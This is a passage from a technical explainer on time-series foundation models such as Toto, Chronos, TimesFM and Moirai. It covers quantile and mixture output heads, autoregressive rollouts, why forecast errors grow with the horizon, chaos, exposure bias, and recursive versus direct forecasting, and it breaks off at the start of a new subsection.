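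Mixtures have a weakness of their own. Suppose an error count stays at exactly zero for hours. A component centered on zero can raise the probability density there by shrinking its scale, and the density has no upper limit, so the loss can fall without end while the forecast becomes absurdly confident. Toto 1.0's training loss therefore gives a weight of only 0.57 to the negative log-likelihood. The remaining 0.43 goes to a term that depends only on the distance between the mixture's mean and the outcome:

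$$\log\left( \tfrac{1}{2} \left( \frac{y_t - \hat y_t}{0.1} \right)^2 + 1 \right) .$$

This term grows only logarithmically for large errors, so outliers do not dominate it. Cohen and colleagues found that adding it improved point forecasts without harming probabilistic ones. They conjecture that it helps keep the mixture from collapsing.

A *categorical* head, as in the first Chronos, returns a probability for each bin. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) describes that model as language modeling over quantized values. Like a mixture, a categorical head can represent a distribution with several peaks.

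A *quantile* head predicts several quantiles and is trained with the pinball loss. For each step, t0 predicts five quantiles and Toto 2.0 predicts nine. Amazon's Chronos-2 predicts 21, from 0.01 to 0.99, according to *Chronos-2* (2026).

### Why quantiles won

Datadog's move from Toto 1.0 to Toto 2.0 is a concrete example of why model builders prefer quantiles. Khwaja and colleagues report that the Student-t mixture worked well in Toto 1.0, which has 151 million parameters. When they trained larger models on broader data, the mixture became numerically unstable at large activations (the numbers inside the network) and diverged when predictions approached zero. They attribute this to the variance term in the mixture's normalization, which also lets the density grow without limit as the scale shrinks.

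The pinball loss cannot fail in this way, because it is never below zero. It also limits the influence of outliers, because its gradient, the push that a miss gives to the forecast in training, depends on the direction of the miss but not its size. A 0.9 quantile that is too low by 1 gets an upward push of 0.9, and so does one that is too low by 100. Under squared error, the pushes would be 2 and 200, and a single extreme spike could disrupt a training step. The disadvantage is that the gradient lacks information about the size of the miss, and Khwaja and colleagues suggest this may be why AdamW, the usual rule for turning gradients into weight updates, worked less well with the new head. They replaced it with NorMuon.

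Quantile heads also need less computation to produce a forecast. Cohen and colleagues drew 256 samples per forecast from Toto 1.0, whereas a quantile head outputs the 0.9 quantile directly.

One drawback of quantile outputs is that if the network predicts each level independently, the 0.8 quantile can come out above the 0.9 quantile. Toto 2.0 handles this by sorting the values when it forecasts. t0 and the decoders that Yehya and colleagues trained are designed so that the quantiles can't come out in the wrong order. In Yehya and colleagues' version, the network predicts the median and a series of positive increments, which it adds in turn to get the higher quantiles and subtracts in turn to get the lower ones.

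The other drawback is harder to fix. Nine quantiles for 6 p.m. and nine for 7 p.m. describe each hour separately, so a grid operator cannot use them to compute the 0.9 quantile of total evening demand. That quantile also depends on whether high demand at 6 p.m. tends to come with high demand at 7 p.m.

### The rollout

A trained decoder predicts $h$ steps ahead. For a longer horizon $H$, it works in rounds:

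1. Scale the context, cut it into patches and embed them.
2. Run the network and apply the output head to the vector of the last patch, which gives a forecast of the next $h$ steps.
3. If the forecasts now cover all $H$ steps, discard any surplus and stop.
4. Otherwise, choose values to stand in for the $h$ steps that nobody has observed yet.
5. Append these values to the context as if they were observations, update the scaling statistics, and return to step 2.

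Most of the work in the later rounds repeats earlier work. New patches never change the vectors of earlier patches, so the program can store the earlier patches' keys and values in a KV cache and compute only the new ones. Salesforce's Moirai team found that, with a context of about 10,000 steps, the cache made forecasting 1,000 steps up to 4 times faster and forecasting 10,000 steps 17 times faster.

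*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of whether such models' uncertainty estimates are accurate, distinguishes three methods for step 4. The simplest appends the median or mean forecast to the input. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt, a faster relative of the first Chronos, use this method, as does Toto 2.0 when it forecasts in rounds. From the second round on, the model processes its earlier forecasts as if they were observed data.

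Toto 1.0 instead draws a random value for each step from the predicted mixture, appends the draws to the input, and forecasts again. It repeats this process from the start to get many separate paths. The 0.9 quantile for an hour is the value that 90% of the paths are below at that hour.

Moirai 2.0 follows one path per quantile. After the first round it has nine quantiles for each step, and it makes nine copies of the context, each extended with one of them. Forecasting from each copy gives nine more quantiles, for a total of 81 candidate values per step. The next round starts from the nine quantiles of these 81 values. Meyer and colleagues do much the same in t0 with five paths. They weight each candidate by the probability mass that its path and level represent, and they do this only once every 1,024 steps.

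The AR(1) model from the start shows the difference. Demand at the origin is 6 gigawatts, and the next hour's demand is 1 plus 0.8 times the current hour's, now with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two hours ahead, the three methods give the following quantiles, in gigawatts:

| What the rollout feeds back | 0.1 quantile | Median | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
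| The median | 5.00 | 5.64 | 6.28 |
| One path for each of these three quantiles | 4.90 | 5.64 | 6.38 |
| A very large number of sampled paths | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.46 |

The last row gives the exact answer for this model. Feeding back the median leaves out the uncertainty about the first hour, so the resulting range is about a fifth too narrow. Using three quantile paths recovers a little over half of the missing width.

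Sampling is exact here because each round predicts a single hour. With patches, both of the richer methods make a questionable assumption about how the hours within a round are related. Toto 1.0's mixture describes each step separately, so a sampled path draws the 64 values in a patch independently, which often makes it more jagged than the real series. A 0.9 path puts every hour at its 90th percentile, but the chance that demand runs at least that high in every hour would be 10% only if the hours were perfectly dependent. Real series usually fall between independence and perfect dependence.

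The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A 1,024-step forecast made 64 steps at a time takes 16 predictions if the model feeds back the median. Nine quantile paths take 136, because the first round needs only one, and 256 sampled paths take about 3,800. A graphics processor can run the paths in parallel, so the running time grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

### TimesFM and the longer output patch

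The number of rounds is $H/h$, rounded up. It depends on the output length and not on the length of the input patches, so a model can read in short patches and predict in long ones. For a horizon of 1,024 steps, the counts are:

| Steps predicted per round | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | first Chronos |
| 32 | 32 | plain next-patch decoder with 32-step patches |
| 64 | 16 | Toto 1.0, Chronos-Bolt |
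| 128 | 8 | TimesFM (2024) |
| 256 | 4 | longest patch that Yehya and colleagues tested |
| 1,024 | 1 | t0, Timestral |

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the 64-step figure for Chronos-Bolt is its default. *Timestral* (2026) describes Timestral, a model family from the company Mistral.

A central feature of TimesFM is that its output patches are longer than its input patches, at 128 steps versus 32. Earlier work had found that predicting a whole long horizon directly tended to beat a rollout, but Das and colleagues couldn't know in advance how long a horizon users of a general-purpose model would want, so they chose these lengths as a compromise. In training, the network learns to predict steps 33 to 160 from the first 32 steps, steps 65 to 192 from the first 64, and so on. The targets overlap, so most time steps count toward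 the loss four times, each time predicted from a different distance. In use, a 256-step forecast takes two rounds instead of the eight that 32-step outputs would need.

To check their choice of output length, Das and colleagues forecast 512 steps ahead on ETT, four datasets of electricity transformer temperatures, with output lengths from 8 to 128 steps. The average error fell with every increase in length. This supports using longer outputs but doesn't show that feeding back predictions caused the extra error at shorter lengths, because a model with longer outputs is also trained directly on more distant steps.

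Many monthly and yearly series are shorter than a very long output patch, so they would provide no complete target to train on. Longer input patches leave fewer points in each training series from which the model can learn to forecast. If one input patch covered the entire context, the model would make only one forecast per run and lose the advantage of the decoder. Das and colleagues tested input patch lengths with a 70-million-parameter version on the Monash archive, a collection of public forecasting datasets. Patches of 16 and 32 steps did best, and they chose 32 because training was almost twice as fast as with 16. The full model then trained in two days on 16 of Google's TPU v5e processor cores.

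TimesFM-3 no longer uses a rollout. It still reads 32-step patches through causal attention, but Jain and Sen (2026) explain in *TimesFM-3* that it is trained with contiguous patch masking and predicts the whole horizon in a single pass, with nine quantiles per step. Its point forecast is the median (*Foundation or Formula*, 2026), whereas the original TimesFM estimated the mean.

### Encoders, and a team that left them

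The main alternative is the bidirectional encoder, which Yehya and colleagues also tested and which Chronos-2 uses (*Chronos-2*, 2025). An encoder doesn't need to forecast in rounds, and it can use later patches to interpret earlier ones. But training is less efficient because later observations influence the vectors of earlier patches, so the network generally has to process the series again for each new forecast origin (*Timestral*). An encoder also learns only by predicting the hidden part of its input. Yehya and colleagues, whose encoders follow the design in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), hide about 40% of each training window and compute the loss only on that part. Their encoders still forecast more accurately than their decoders.

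Salesforce's Moirai 1.0 was a masked encoder, trained to predict a randomly chosen stretch hidden at the end of each series. Its successor, Moirai 2.0, is a causal decoder. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moirai 2.0* that the masked training wasted data. If the hidden part is 15% of a series of 100 patches, only 15 patches contribute to the loss, all from one forecast origin, while a causal decoder gets 99 next-patch losses from the same series. They add that a decoder suits users who extend a forecast bit by bit, because it can reuse its cache, while an encoder must redo its computation each time.

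The practical gain is smaller than the ratio of 99 to 15 because Liu and colleagues train on only the last 70% of each series. They compute the mean and standard deviation from the first 30% to keep the scaling causal. They also discard series whose later part differs too much from the first, because these destabilized training. This probably removes some of the best examples of sudden changes in level.

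Moirai 2.0 also replaces the mixture head with nine quantiles, uses a single patch size, and predicts several patches from each position. Liu and colleagues made most of the changes one at a time and scored each version on GIFT-Eval. Both measures are relative to the seasonal naive forecast, and lower is better.

| Change, added to the version above | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0 small (masked encoder) | 0.946 | 0.650 |
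| Causal decoder | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training corpus | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| One path per quantile in the rollout | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Random masking of half the input patches | 0.772 | 0.560 |
| Several patches predicted at once | 0.739 | 0.527 |
| Residual block as output layer (final Moirai 2.0) | 0.728 | 0.516 |

In Liu and colleagues' table, the new corpus and the quantile loss account for 85% of the total reduction in MASE and 70% of the reduction in CRPS. The decoder and the quantile-path rollout together account for about 12% and 17%, although the paper concludes that they produced most of the improvement. Switching from encoder to decoder on the same data, which directly tests the data-efficiency argument, lowered CRPS by less than 1%.

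The shares are rough because they depend on the order in which the changes were made. The decoder may also have helped more once there was more training data, which the table cannot show. The new corpus includes the training portions of GIFT-Eval's own datasets. The test values were excluded, but the model had seen earlier parts of the series on which Liu and colleagues tested it, so some of the gain from the corpus may not carry over to unfamiliar data.

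The quantile loss is the best-supported change and gave the largest drop in MASE of any step. Some improvement in CRPS is expected, because the benchmark computes CRPS from the same nine pinball losses that the model minimizes in training. But MASE, which measures only the point forecast, fell by 12%, compared with 5% for CRPS, so the benefit didn't come only from training on the evaluation metric.

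## Why errors grow when predictions are fed back

When a decoder forecasts in rounds, its errors usually grow with the horizon. The feedback is an obvious suspect, but it explains only part of the growth. Four things make distant forecasts worse, and two of them affect every forecasting method. For a forecast of Victorian demand made at midnight for 6 p.m., they might look like this:

| Cause | Example | Does it affect a direct forecast? |
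|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable noise | A smelter trips at 6 p.m. | Yes |
| Missing observations | A smelter tripped at 3 p.m. and is still down. A forecast made at 5 p.m. could use this, but one made at midnight can't. | Yes |
| A wrong one-step model | The model slightly underestimates how long high demand lasts, and repeats the mistake in every round. | It has errors of its own but doesn't repeat them |
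| Unfamiliar inputs | The predicted morning is smoother than any real morning in the training data. | No |

Only the repeated model error and the unfamiliar inputs count as error accumulation, the part of the error that comes from feedback.

### The error of a perfect model

The AR(1) model is simple enough to separate these causes exactly. Take a series with an average of zero, a coefficient of $\phi = 0.9$ and independent noise with a variance of 1:

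$$y_{t+1} = 0.9\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} .$$

Substituting the equation into itself gives $y_{T+2} = 0.81\, y_T + 0.9\, \varepsilon_{T+1} + \varepsilon_{T+2}$, and after $h$ steps

$$y_{T+h} = \phi^h y_T + \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \phi^k \varepsilon_{T+h-k} .$$

The noise terms average zero and nobody knows them at the origin, so the best forecast is $\phi^h y_T$. The sum is its error. Because the noise terms are independent, their variances add up:

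$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error at step } h) = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \phi^{2k} = \frac{1 - \phi^{2h}}{1 - \phi^2} .$$

The variance of the forecast error is 1 at one step, 1.81 at two, about 3.4 at five and about 4.6 at ten. It levels off near 5.3, the variance of the series itself. By then the forecast is close to zero, and knowing the starting value no longer helps.

Of the 4.6 at step 10, only 1 is noise that nobody could have predicted at step 9. The other 3.6 comes from the shocks at steps 1 to 9, each of which fades by a tenth per step. A forecaster who had seen the series up to step 9 would know their combined effect.

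None of this comes from feedback. A rollout multiplies by 0.9 ten times, and a direct forecast multiplies once by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so they give the same number. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any stable autoregressive process, the best forecast $h$ steps ahead equals the rollout of the best one-step forecast.

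For nonlinear series, the equality does not hold if the model feeds back a single number. If the next value is the square of the current one, and the current one is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the next value is certainly 1. But a model that feeds back the average, 0, predicts 0. Sampled paths avoid this problem because the model feeds back a possible value on each path instead of an average.

### One wrong coefficient, applied many times

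Suppose the forecaster estimates the coefficient as 0.85 instead of 0.9. An error of this size is ordinary, since the standard error of the estimate is about 0.04 with 100 observations. Starting from $y_T = 10$, the average outcome after $h$ steps is $10 \times 0.9^h$, while the rollout predicts $10 \times 0.85^h$.

| Step | Average outcome | Forecast | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 8.50 | 0.50 |
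| 2 | 8.10 | 7.23 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 5.22 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 2.72 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 1.85 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| 32 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The error triples by step 8 and then shrinks. Write $m_h$ for the average outcome at step $h$ and $e_h$ for the error in the table. Then

$$e_{h+1} = 0.85\, e_h + 0.05\, m_h .$$

Each step keeps 85% of the old error and adds a new error equal to 5% of the current level. While the level is high, the new error is larger than the 15% of the old error that is lost, so the total error grows. After step 8, the level is so low that the new error is smaller than the loss, and the total error shrinks.

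In this example, the wrong coefficient adds less to the expected squared error than noise and missing observations do, even at step 8, where its effect is largest. At that step, the coefficient adds $1.58^2 \approx 2.5$, while noise and missing observations add 4.3.

When the true coefficient is 1 instead, the series is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent and the average outcome stays at 10. If the forecaster estimates 1.02, the forecast is $10 \times 1.02^h$. Its error is 0.2 at step 1, 2.2 at step 10, 16.9 at step 50 and 62 at step 100, and it grows without limit. The standard deviation of the noise also grows without limit, but only as the square root of the horizon. The error from the coefficient is larger than that standard deviation by step 18 and six times as large by step 100.

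An error of 0.02 in the coefficient thus made the forecast far worse than an error of 0.05 did, because it moved the estimate to the other side of 1. This case is not unusual, since many economic series behave almost like random walks. A direct forecast also has to estimate its coefficients, and which approach is more accurate depends on the bias and variance of each. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources of error.

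### From a coefficient to a network

In a neural network no single coefficient multiplies the error, but its derivative plays the same role. Let $g$ be the function that maps the current input to the next prediction, and let $\delta_t$ be the error that it makes in one step from true inputs. If the input is already slightly wrong by $e_t$, then

$$e_{t+1} \approx g'(y_t)\, e_t + \delta_t .$$

For AR(1), $g'$ is the estimated coefficient, 0.85 or 1.02. For a decoder that reads a whole context, $g'$ is a matrix of how strongly each predicted value responds to each input value. Each round multiplies the existing error by this matrix and adds a new error.

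*Closing the Loop* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, uses this recursion to distinguish two cases. If repeated multiplication by the matrix stretches errors, they grow exponentially with the horizon, and a smaller one-step error only delays this. If every multiplication shrinks an error to at most a fraction $q$ of its size, and no one-step error is larger than $\gamma$, then the total error cannot settle above $\gamma/(1-q)$. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound for a model with an added correction, but the same argument covers any model that already shrinks errors. In the example with the coefficient of 0.85, the bound is $0.5/0.15 \approx 3.3$, about twice the error that occurred.

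The error in a rollout depends on the product of the stretching factors in all the regions it passes through, so shrinking in some regions can outweigh stretching in others. Zhang and colleagues call the divergence of ordinary rollouts inevitable because training does nothing to keep the stretching factor below 1 and large networks typically exceed 1 in some regions, but these reasons do not establish that divergence is inevitable.

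In long rollouts, the forecasts of existing models mostly flatten or start repeating instead of growing without limit. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) ran several foundation models for 10,000 steps in *Position*, a paper that urges forecasters to use dynamical systems theory. The original Chronos, Chronos-2, Panda and TiRex all ended at a constant value or in a repeating cycle. The only foundation model that kept the long-run behavior of the original series was DynaMix, which two of the researchers had developed. Some of the models trained on single datasets did diverge. Ten thousand steps is much further than most users forecast, but the test indicates that foundation models' rollouts don't typically grow without limit.

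In seasonal series, feeding predictions back can preserve an error without shrinking or stretching it. Suppose a model has learned a daily cycle and a disturbance pushes its rollout off course. An error in height tends to die out as the rollout returns to the cycle, but an error in timing stays, because a cycle that runs an hour late is just as valid. The timing errors from each round therefore add up.

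*Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes* (2026) studies a recurrent network that predicts the swirling flow behind a blunt obstacle. Its main finding is that the rollout error is accumulated phase drift, meaning that the predicted rhythm moves steadily out of step with the real flow. In a forecast of hourly demand, a model that had learned a daily cycle of 24.1 hours instead of 24 would be three hours late after a month. If the cycle is a plain sine wave, a forecast more than four hours out of step has a larger average error than a flat line at the mean.

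### Chaotic series

In some systems the true rule amplifies errors, so they grow even when the model is perfect. The standard toy example is the logistic map, $y_{t+1} = 4 y_t (1 - y_t)$, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. If the true starting value is 0.300 but the measurement is 0.301, the error grows over repeated steps even though the forecaster applies the exact rule without error.

| Step | True series | Forecast | Gap |
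|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

After ten steps the forecast is useless. The gap does not grow at every step, because the derivative, $4(1 - 2y)$, varies along the path. At step 2 the series is close to 0.5, where the derivative is small, and the gap shrinks. What matters in the long run is the average growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent:

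$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \left| f'(y_t) \right| ,$$

where $f$ is the true rule. In systems with several variables, the derivatives are matrices, and the largest exponent is the growth rate of the most strongly stretched direction. Durstewitz and colleagues give the usual definition of chaos, which is a largest exponent above zero in a system whose values stay bounded. For the logistic map $\lambda = \ln 2$, so a small error doubles at each step on average. A stable cycle has a largest exponent of exactly zero, which is why timing errors on it persist.

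The inverse of the exponent, $1/\lambda$, is the Lyapunov time. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in this time, which makes it a natural unit for the forecast horizon. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) puts the practical limit of prediction at 3 to 5 Lyapunov times. In its tests on 135 simulated chaotic systems, the best method stayed close to the true path for more than one Lyapunov time on average, longer than any of the trained models it was compared with.

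Noise further shortens the time over which a system can be predicted. Durstewitz and colleagues started three runs of the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, from exactly the same point. The runs soon separated with 1% noise. The researchers call prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless when the noise is 10%.

Better measurements help only a little. Making the measurement in the logistic example a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by about ten steps, because the error roughly doubles each step and $2^{10}$ is roughly a thousand. A direct forecast from the same measurement has the same limit as a rollout, so chaos makes some distant forecasts fail whether or not predictions are fed back.

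In *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics*, Perciavalle, Gallo and colleagues (October 2026) measured how errors grow in forecasts of a quantum system they describe as chaotic. They simulated a chain of ten qubits from 500 different starting states and recorded 55 measurable quantities over 800 time steps. They then trained two models on 400 of the simulations to predict the last 300 steps from the first 500. One was an encoder-decoder transformer, which predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as input. The other was DLinear, a simple linear model that predicts all 300 steps at once.

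On the 100 held-out simulations, DLinear's error rose at first and then stayed roughly level. The transformer's error swung up and down, with peaks that grew as the horizon lengthened, as expected when errors accumulate. However, the growth was not worst where the system was chaotic. The transformer forecast about as well as DLinear from starting states that lead to chaotic behavior, but much worse near the states that produce long-lasting, regular revivals. The transformer's average error was well above its median, which means that a minority of the simulations accounted for most of the error.

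Chaos in the sense of a positive Lyapunov exponent can't explain the result, because the equation that governs quantum states never drives two nearby states apart. Perciavalle and colleagues did not measure an exponent. "Quantum chaos" describes how thoroughly the system explores its possible states. After this mixing, measurable averages tend to settle down, which probably makes them easy to forecast. To predict the regular revivals, the model must get their timing right for hundreds of rounds, so timing drift is a plausible explanation, though the study did not include a test for it. How much of the difference came from feedback is also unclear, because the two models differ in architecture as well as in forecasting method.

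### Inputs that never occur in the data

A linear model such as AR(1) applies the same rule to every input, realistic or not. A neural network, however, can make sensible predictions from realistic inputs and erratic ones from other inputs. Researchers use the term exposure bias for the mismatch between teacher forcing and a rollout.

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) formalize this problem in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*. One-step training determines a model's output only on inputs that can occur in the data. If a rollout leaves that set, two models with the same one-step error can give different forecasts, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. The paper separates the disagreement between two such models after two steps into two parts. The first is the familiar amplification, in which the model's derivative multiplies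 the disagreement from the first step, and the second is the models' disagreement about the unfamiliar input itself.

More training data does not always help, because the correct prediction for the same input values can differ between the real series and a rollout. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, a model reads only the last two values of a series whose next value also depends on earlier ones. When 0 and 1 occur in the real series, the next value is −1, but the same pair can arise in a rollout where the correct next value is +1. No rule that reads only these two numbers can be right in both cases. Marking each input as observed or predicted solves the problem in this example.

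Green and colleagues tested whether rollouts give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. They trained small networks on three series, then trained a linear classifier to tell real inputs from rollout inputs. On ETTh1, the classifier did better the further the rollout went. The effect was moderate on the second series, MG, and weak on weather data.

A classifier's success at telling rollouts from real series does not show that the inputs do any harm. A rollout of average values is easy to recognize because it lacks the hour-to-hour noise of a real series. The AR(1) forecast, a smooth decay from 10 towards 0, looks nothing like a real noisy path, yet it is the best possible forecast.

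A more direct test is whether training on rollout inputs reduces the error. Green and colleagues tried *scheduled sampling*, which mixes the model's own predictions into its training inputs, both with and without marking which values were predicted. The table shows the squared error in the last third of the horizon divided by the error under ordinary teacher forcing, so values below 1 are improvements.

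| Series | Scheduled sampling | With predicted values marked |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| MG | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Weather | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Only the gains on MG, of 11 to 13%, clearly exceed the variation between runs. On ETTh1, where rollout inputs were easiest to recognize, plain scheduled sampling made forecasts worse. Unfamiliar inputs thus seem to make forecasts slightly worse, by an amount that depends on the series. These networks were small and forecast one step at a time, so a large pretrained decoder that forecasts in patches may respond differently.

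*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) considers a model that predicts a full probability distribution for each step and samples from it. If the histories come from real data, the model's mismatch with the true distribution adds up over the steps. But when the model generates its own histories, one mistake can lead to others, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the horizon.

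Suppose that at each step a rollout has a 1% chance of reaching an input the model can't handle, and that every prediction from then on is bad. The expected number of bad steps is about 0.5 in a rollout of 10 steps and about 2 in a rollout of 20, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. If the model could recover immediately, doubling the horizon would only double it. The paper leaves open whether real forecasters come close to the worst case, since it tests only models that predict single values.

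### What theory proves about transformers

Because attention recomputes its weights for every context, a transformer can in principle infer the rule behind a new series from the context alone. Two theoretical papers examine how well it can do this on data from an autoregressive process. They make different assumptions and mostly address different questions, so their conclusions are less opposed than they sound.

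Zhou and colleagues study a stripped-down transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns comparisons into weights, and without the small networks between attention layers. Its input is a table whose columns are overlapping windows of the series. For AR(1), in the simplest case they work out, a single layer forecasts

$$\hat y_{n+1} = \alpha \, S_n \, y_n, \qquad S_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} y_i\, y_{i+1} ,$$

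where $\alpha$ is a trained constant. The average product of neighboring values, $S_n$, measures how strongly each value depends on the one before. With a very long context, $\alpha S_n$ settles at the true coefficient. With a short one, $S_n$ fluctuates from one context to the next, so the layer multiplies the last value by a coefficient that is a little off.

The main theorem shows that, for any number of lags, a one-layer model always has a larger expected squared error than the best linear predictor. For normally distributed noise, the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Adding layers can reduce the difference, but the model's error can't fall below the linear predictor's.

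No model could beat the best linear predictor in the theorem, because the data come from a linear rule and the predictor uses that rule with its true coefficients. A forecaster given a new series has to estimate the coefficients, and an ordinary regression on $n$ values with $p$ lags also has an extra error of roughly $p/n$ times the noise variance. An extra error of order $1/n$ is therefore usual when learning from the context. The theorem's finding specific to linear attention is that one layer has this extra error even when its weights are tuned to the exact process it will forecast.

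Zhou and colleagues generated series of 50,000 steps and trained both an attention model and a regression on the same series they later forecast. The attention model improved with longer contexts, up to 200 steps beyond the number of lags, and with more layers, up to five, but the regression remained more accurate. Standard softmax attention did slightly better than linear attention but was also less accurate than the regression. We can learn little from this about zero-shot forecasting, where the regression would have only the context to learn from. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that transformers can't forecast time series. They claim only that transformers can't do much better than simple linear models.

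Wu, He and colleagues (2026) give a more favorable account in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, an analysis of Salesforce's Moirai. An earlier version, *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), proves in detail that some choice of weights lets a transformer fit an autoregressive model to whatever series it receives. The first layers copy earlier values so that each position holds a value together with its lags. Each later layer performs one step of gradient descent on the autoregressive coefficients to reduce the squared error on the context. The forecast gets exponentially closer to that of a least-squares regression as the number of layers grows.

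Gradient descent converges more slowly when the lags are similar, as in a slowly changing series, where neighboring values carry almost the same information. With two lags whose correlation is 0.9, the formula in the proof gives about 88 layers for each tenfold reduction of the error, while t0 has 24 layers in total. The proof shows that a transformer can do regression, but trained models are unlikely to do it this way.

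The result holds only for attention that uses a simpler function than softmax, and the main theorems cover only autoregressive data with a maximum number of lags and covariates. The regression must also be numerically well behaved. In a second theorem, the error on new series falls with the square root of the number of training series, provided that the values in each series depend only weakly on one another. This condition rules out many strongly seasonal or trending series.

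In experiments with synthetic data, a 12-layer Moirai trained from scratch behaved much like least squares as the context grew, and did better than least squares on series with more covariates than it had seen in training. A likely reason is that the generated coefficients were all small, and training on such data biases a model toward small coefficients.

Wu and colleagues predict a single hidden value at the end of the series, so neither their proof nor their experiments cover rollouts. A transformer that matched least squares exactly would still have the same estimation error. If least squares estimates a coefficient as 0.85 instead of 0.9, the transformer's predictions reflect that error, and a rollout repeats it at every step.

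### Collapse to the mean

Zhou and colleagues do analyze rollouts, and they report that forecasts collapse to the mean while errors compound exponentially. For a stable autoregressive process, their formula for the best possible predictor is

$$\text{MSE}(h) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \psi_k^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance and $\psi_k$ is the effect that a shock still has after $k$ steps. For AR(1), $\psi_k = \phi^k$, which gives the variance formula from the start of this section.

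The mean squared error rises toward a ceiling, the variance of the series. The gap to that ceiling shrinks exponentially, so the error grows more and more slowly. With a coefficient of 0.9, the error reaches half of the ceiling after about 3.3 steps.

The rollout does not cause the collapse, since the best direct forecast collapses in the same way. Zhou and colleagues show that attention's rollouts reach any given level of error no later than those of the best linear predictor, and generally sooner. In their test, the forecasts of both an attention layer and a regression went flat during a 50-step rollout of a process with five lags, and the attention layer's got worse first. However, the layer had a context of only eight values, which gives just three complete examples for estimating five coefficients.

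A flat forecast can therefore be right for a stable AR(1) series, but for a strongly seasonal series, or a chaotic one over a short horizon, it misses structure that a better model could predict. *Context parroting* (2025) gave foundation models 512 points of a Lorenz series and found that most underestimated the oscillations, for example by moving quickly to the mean. The first Chronos did very well by finding an earlier stretch of the context that resembled the present and copying what came next.

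Sampling makes the difference easier to see. A model that draws each value from its predicted distribution should produce paths that fluctuate as much as the real series, even where their average is flat. If the sampled paths also go flat, the model is no longer reproducing the series' behavior. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* notes that a model that samples this way doesn't collapse, and that it can be exact for a process closely related to AR(1).

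### Why true inputs are the wrong comparison

A common way to measure error accumulation is to run the model twice, once as a rollout, with its own predictions fed back as input, and once with the true values as input at every step. The difference between the two runs' errors appears to be the error added by feeding predictions back. Zhou and colleagues plot both runs for their 50-step test.

The comparison is misleading because true inputs remove the model's mistakes and also add information that arrived after the forecast began. In the Victorian example, a run on true inputs would have the 3 p.m. smelter trip in its context when it forecast 6 p.m., but no forecast made at midnight could include the trip.

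The AR(1) example shows how large the effect is. With the correct coefficient of 0.9, a run on true inputs has an expected squared error of 1 at every step, while the rollout has 4.3 at step 8. The rollout looks more than four times as bad, although it is the best forecast possible and has no error accumulation at all. The wrong coefficient of 0.85, starting from 10, gives these expected squared errors at step 8:

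| Forecast of step 8 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Wrong model, run on true inputs | 1.07 |
| Best possible forecast from the origin | 4.29 |
| Wrong model, rollout | 6.78 |

The rollout's error is 5.7 higher than that of the run on true inputs. Of this, 2.5 comes from repeatedly applying the wrong coefficient, and 3.2 comes from not having seven observations that the other run had.

The right benchmark for a rollout is a forecast from the same origin with the same information. For simulated data, researchers can calculate the best such forecast. For real data nobody knows it, so they have to train a direct forecaster and compare the rollout with its forecasts. The result also depends on how well they trained the direct forecaster, and on whether the two models differ in anything besides the feedback.

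## Many short predictions or one long one

Econometricians were comparing rollouts with direct forecasts well before neural forecasters existed, and neither approach has turned out to be better everywhere.

### The two strategies

The *recursive* strategy fits one model, $f$, to predict a single step ahead. To reach step $h$, it applies $f$ to its own output $h$ times. With $p$ lags, the first two forecasts are

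$$\hat y_{T+1} = f(y_T, y_{T-1}, \dots, y_{T-p+1}), \qquad \hat y_{T+2} = f(\hat y_{T+1}, y_T, \dots, y_{T-p+2}) .$$

The *direct* strategy fits a separate model $g_h$ for each distance and gives all of them the same observed values:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = g_h(y_T, y_{T-1}, \dots, y_{T-p+1}) .$$

The recursive strategy uses one model for a 720-step forecast, while the direct strategy uses 720, one for each step. Neural forecasters usually combine the 720 models into a single network with 720 outputs, which share every layer except the last.

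Many networks fall between these extremes by predicting a block of $L$ steps in each round. Setting $L = 1$ gives pure recursion, and setting $L$ to at least the length of the horizon gives a direct forecast.

### When the model is right, and when it is wrong

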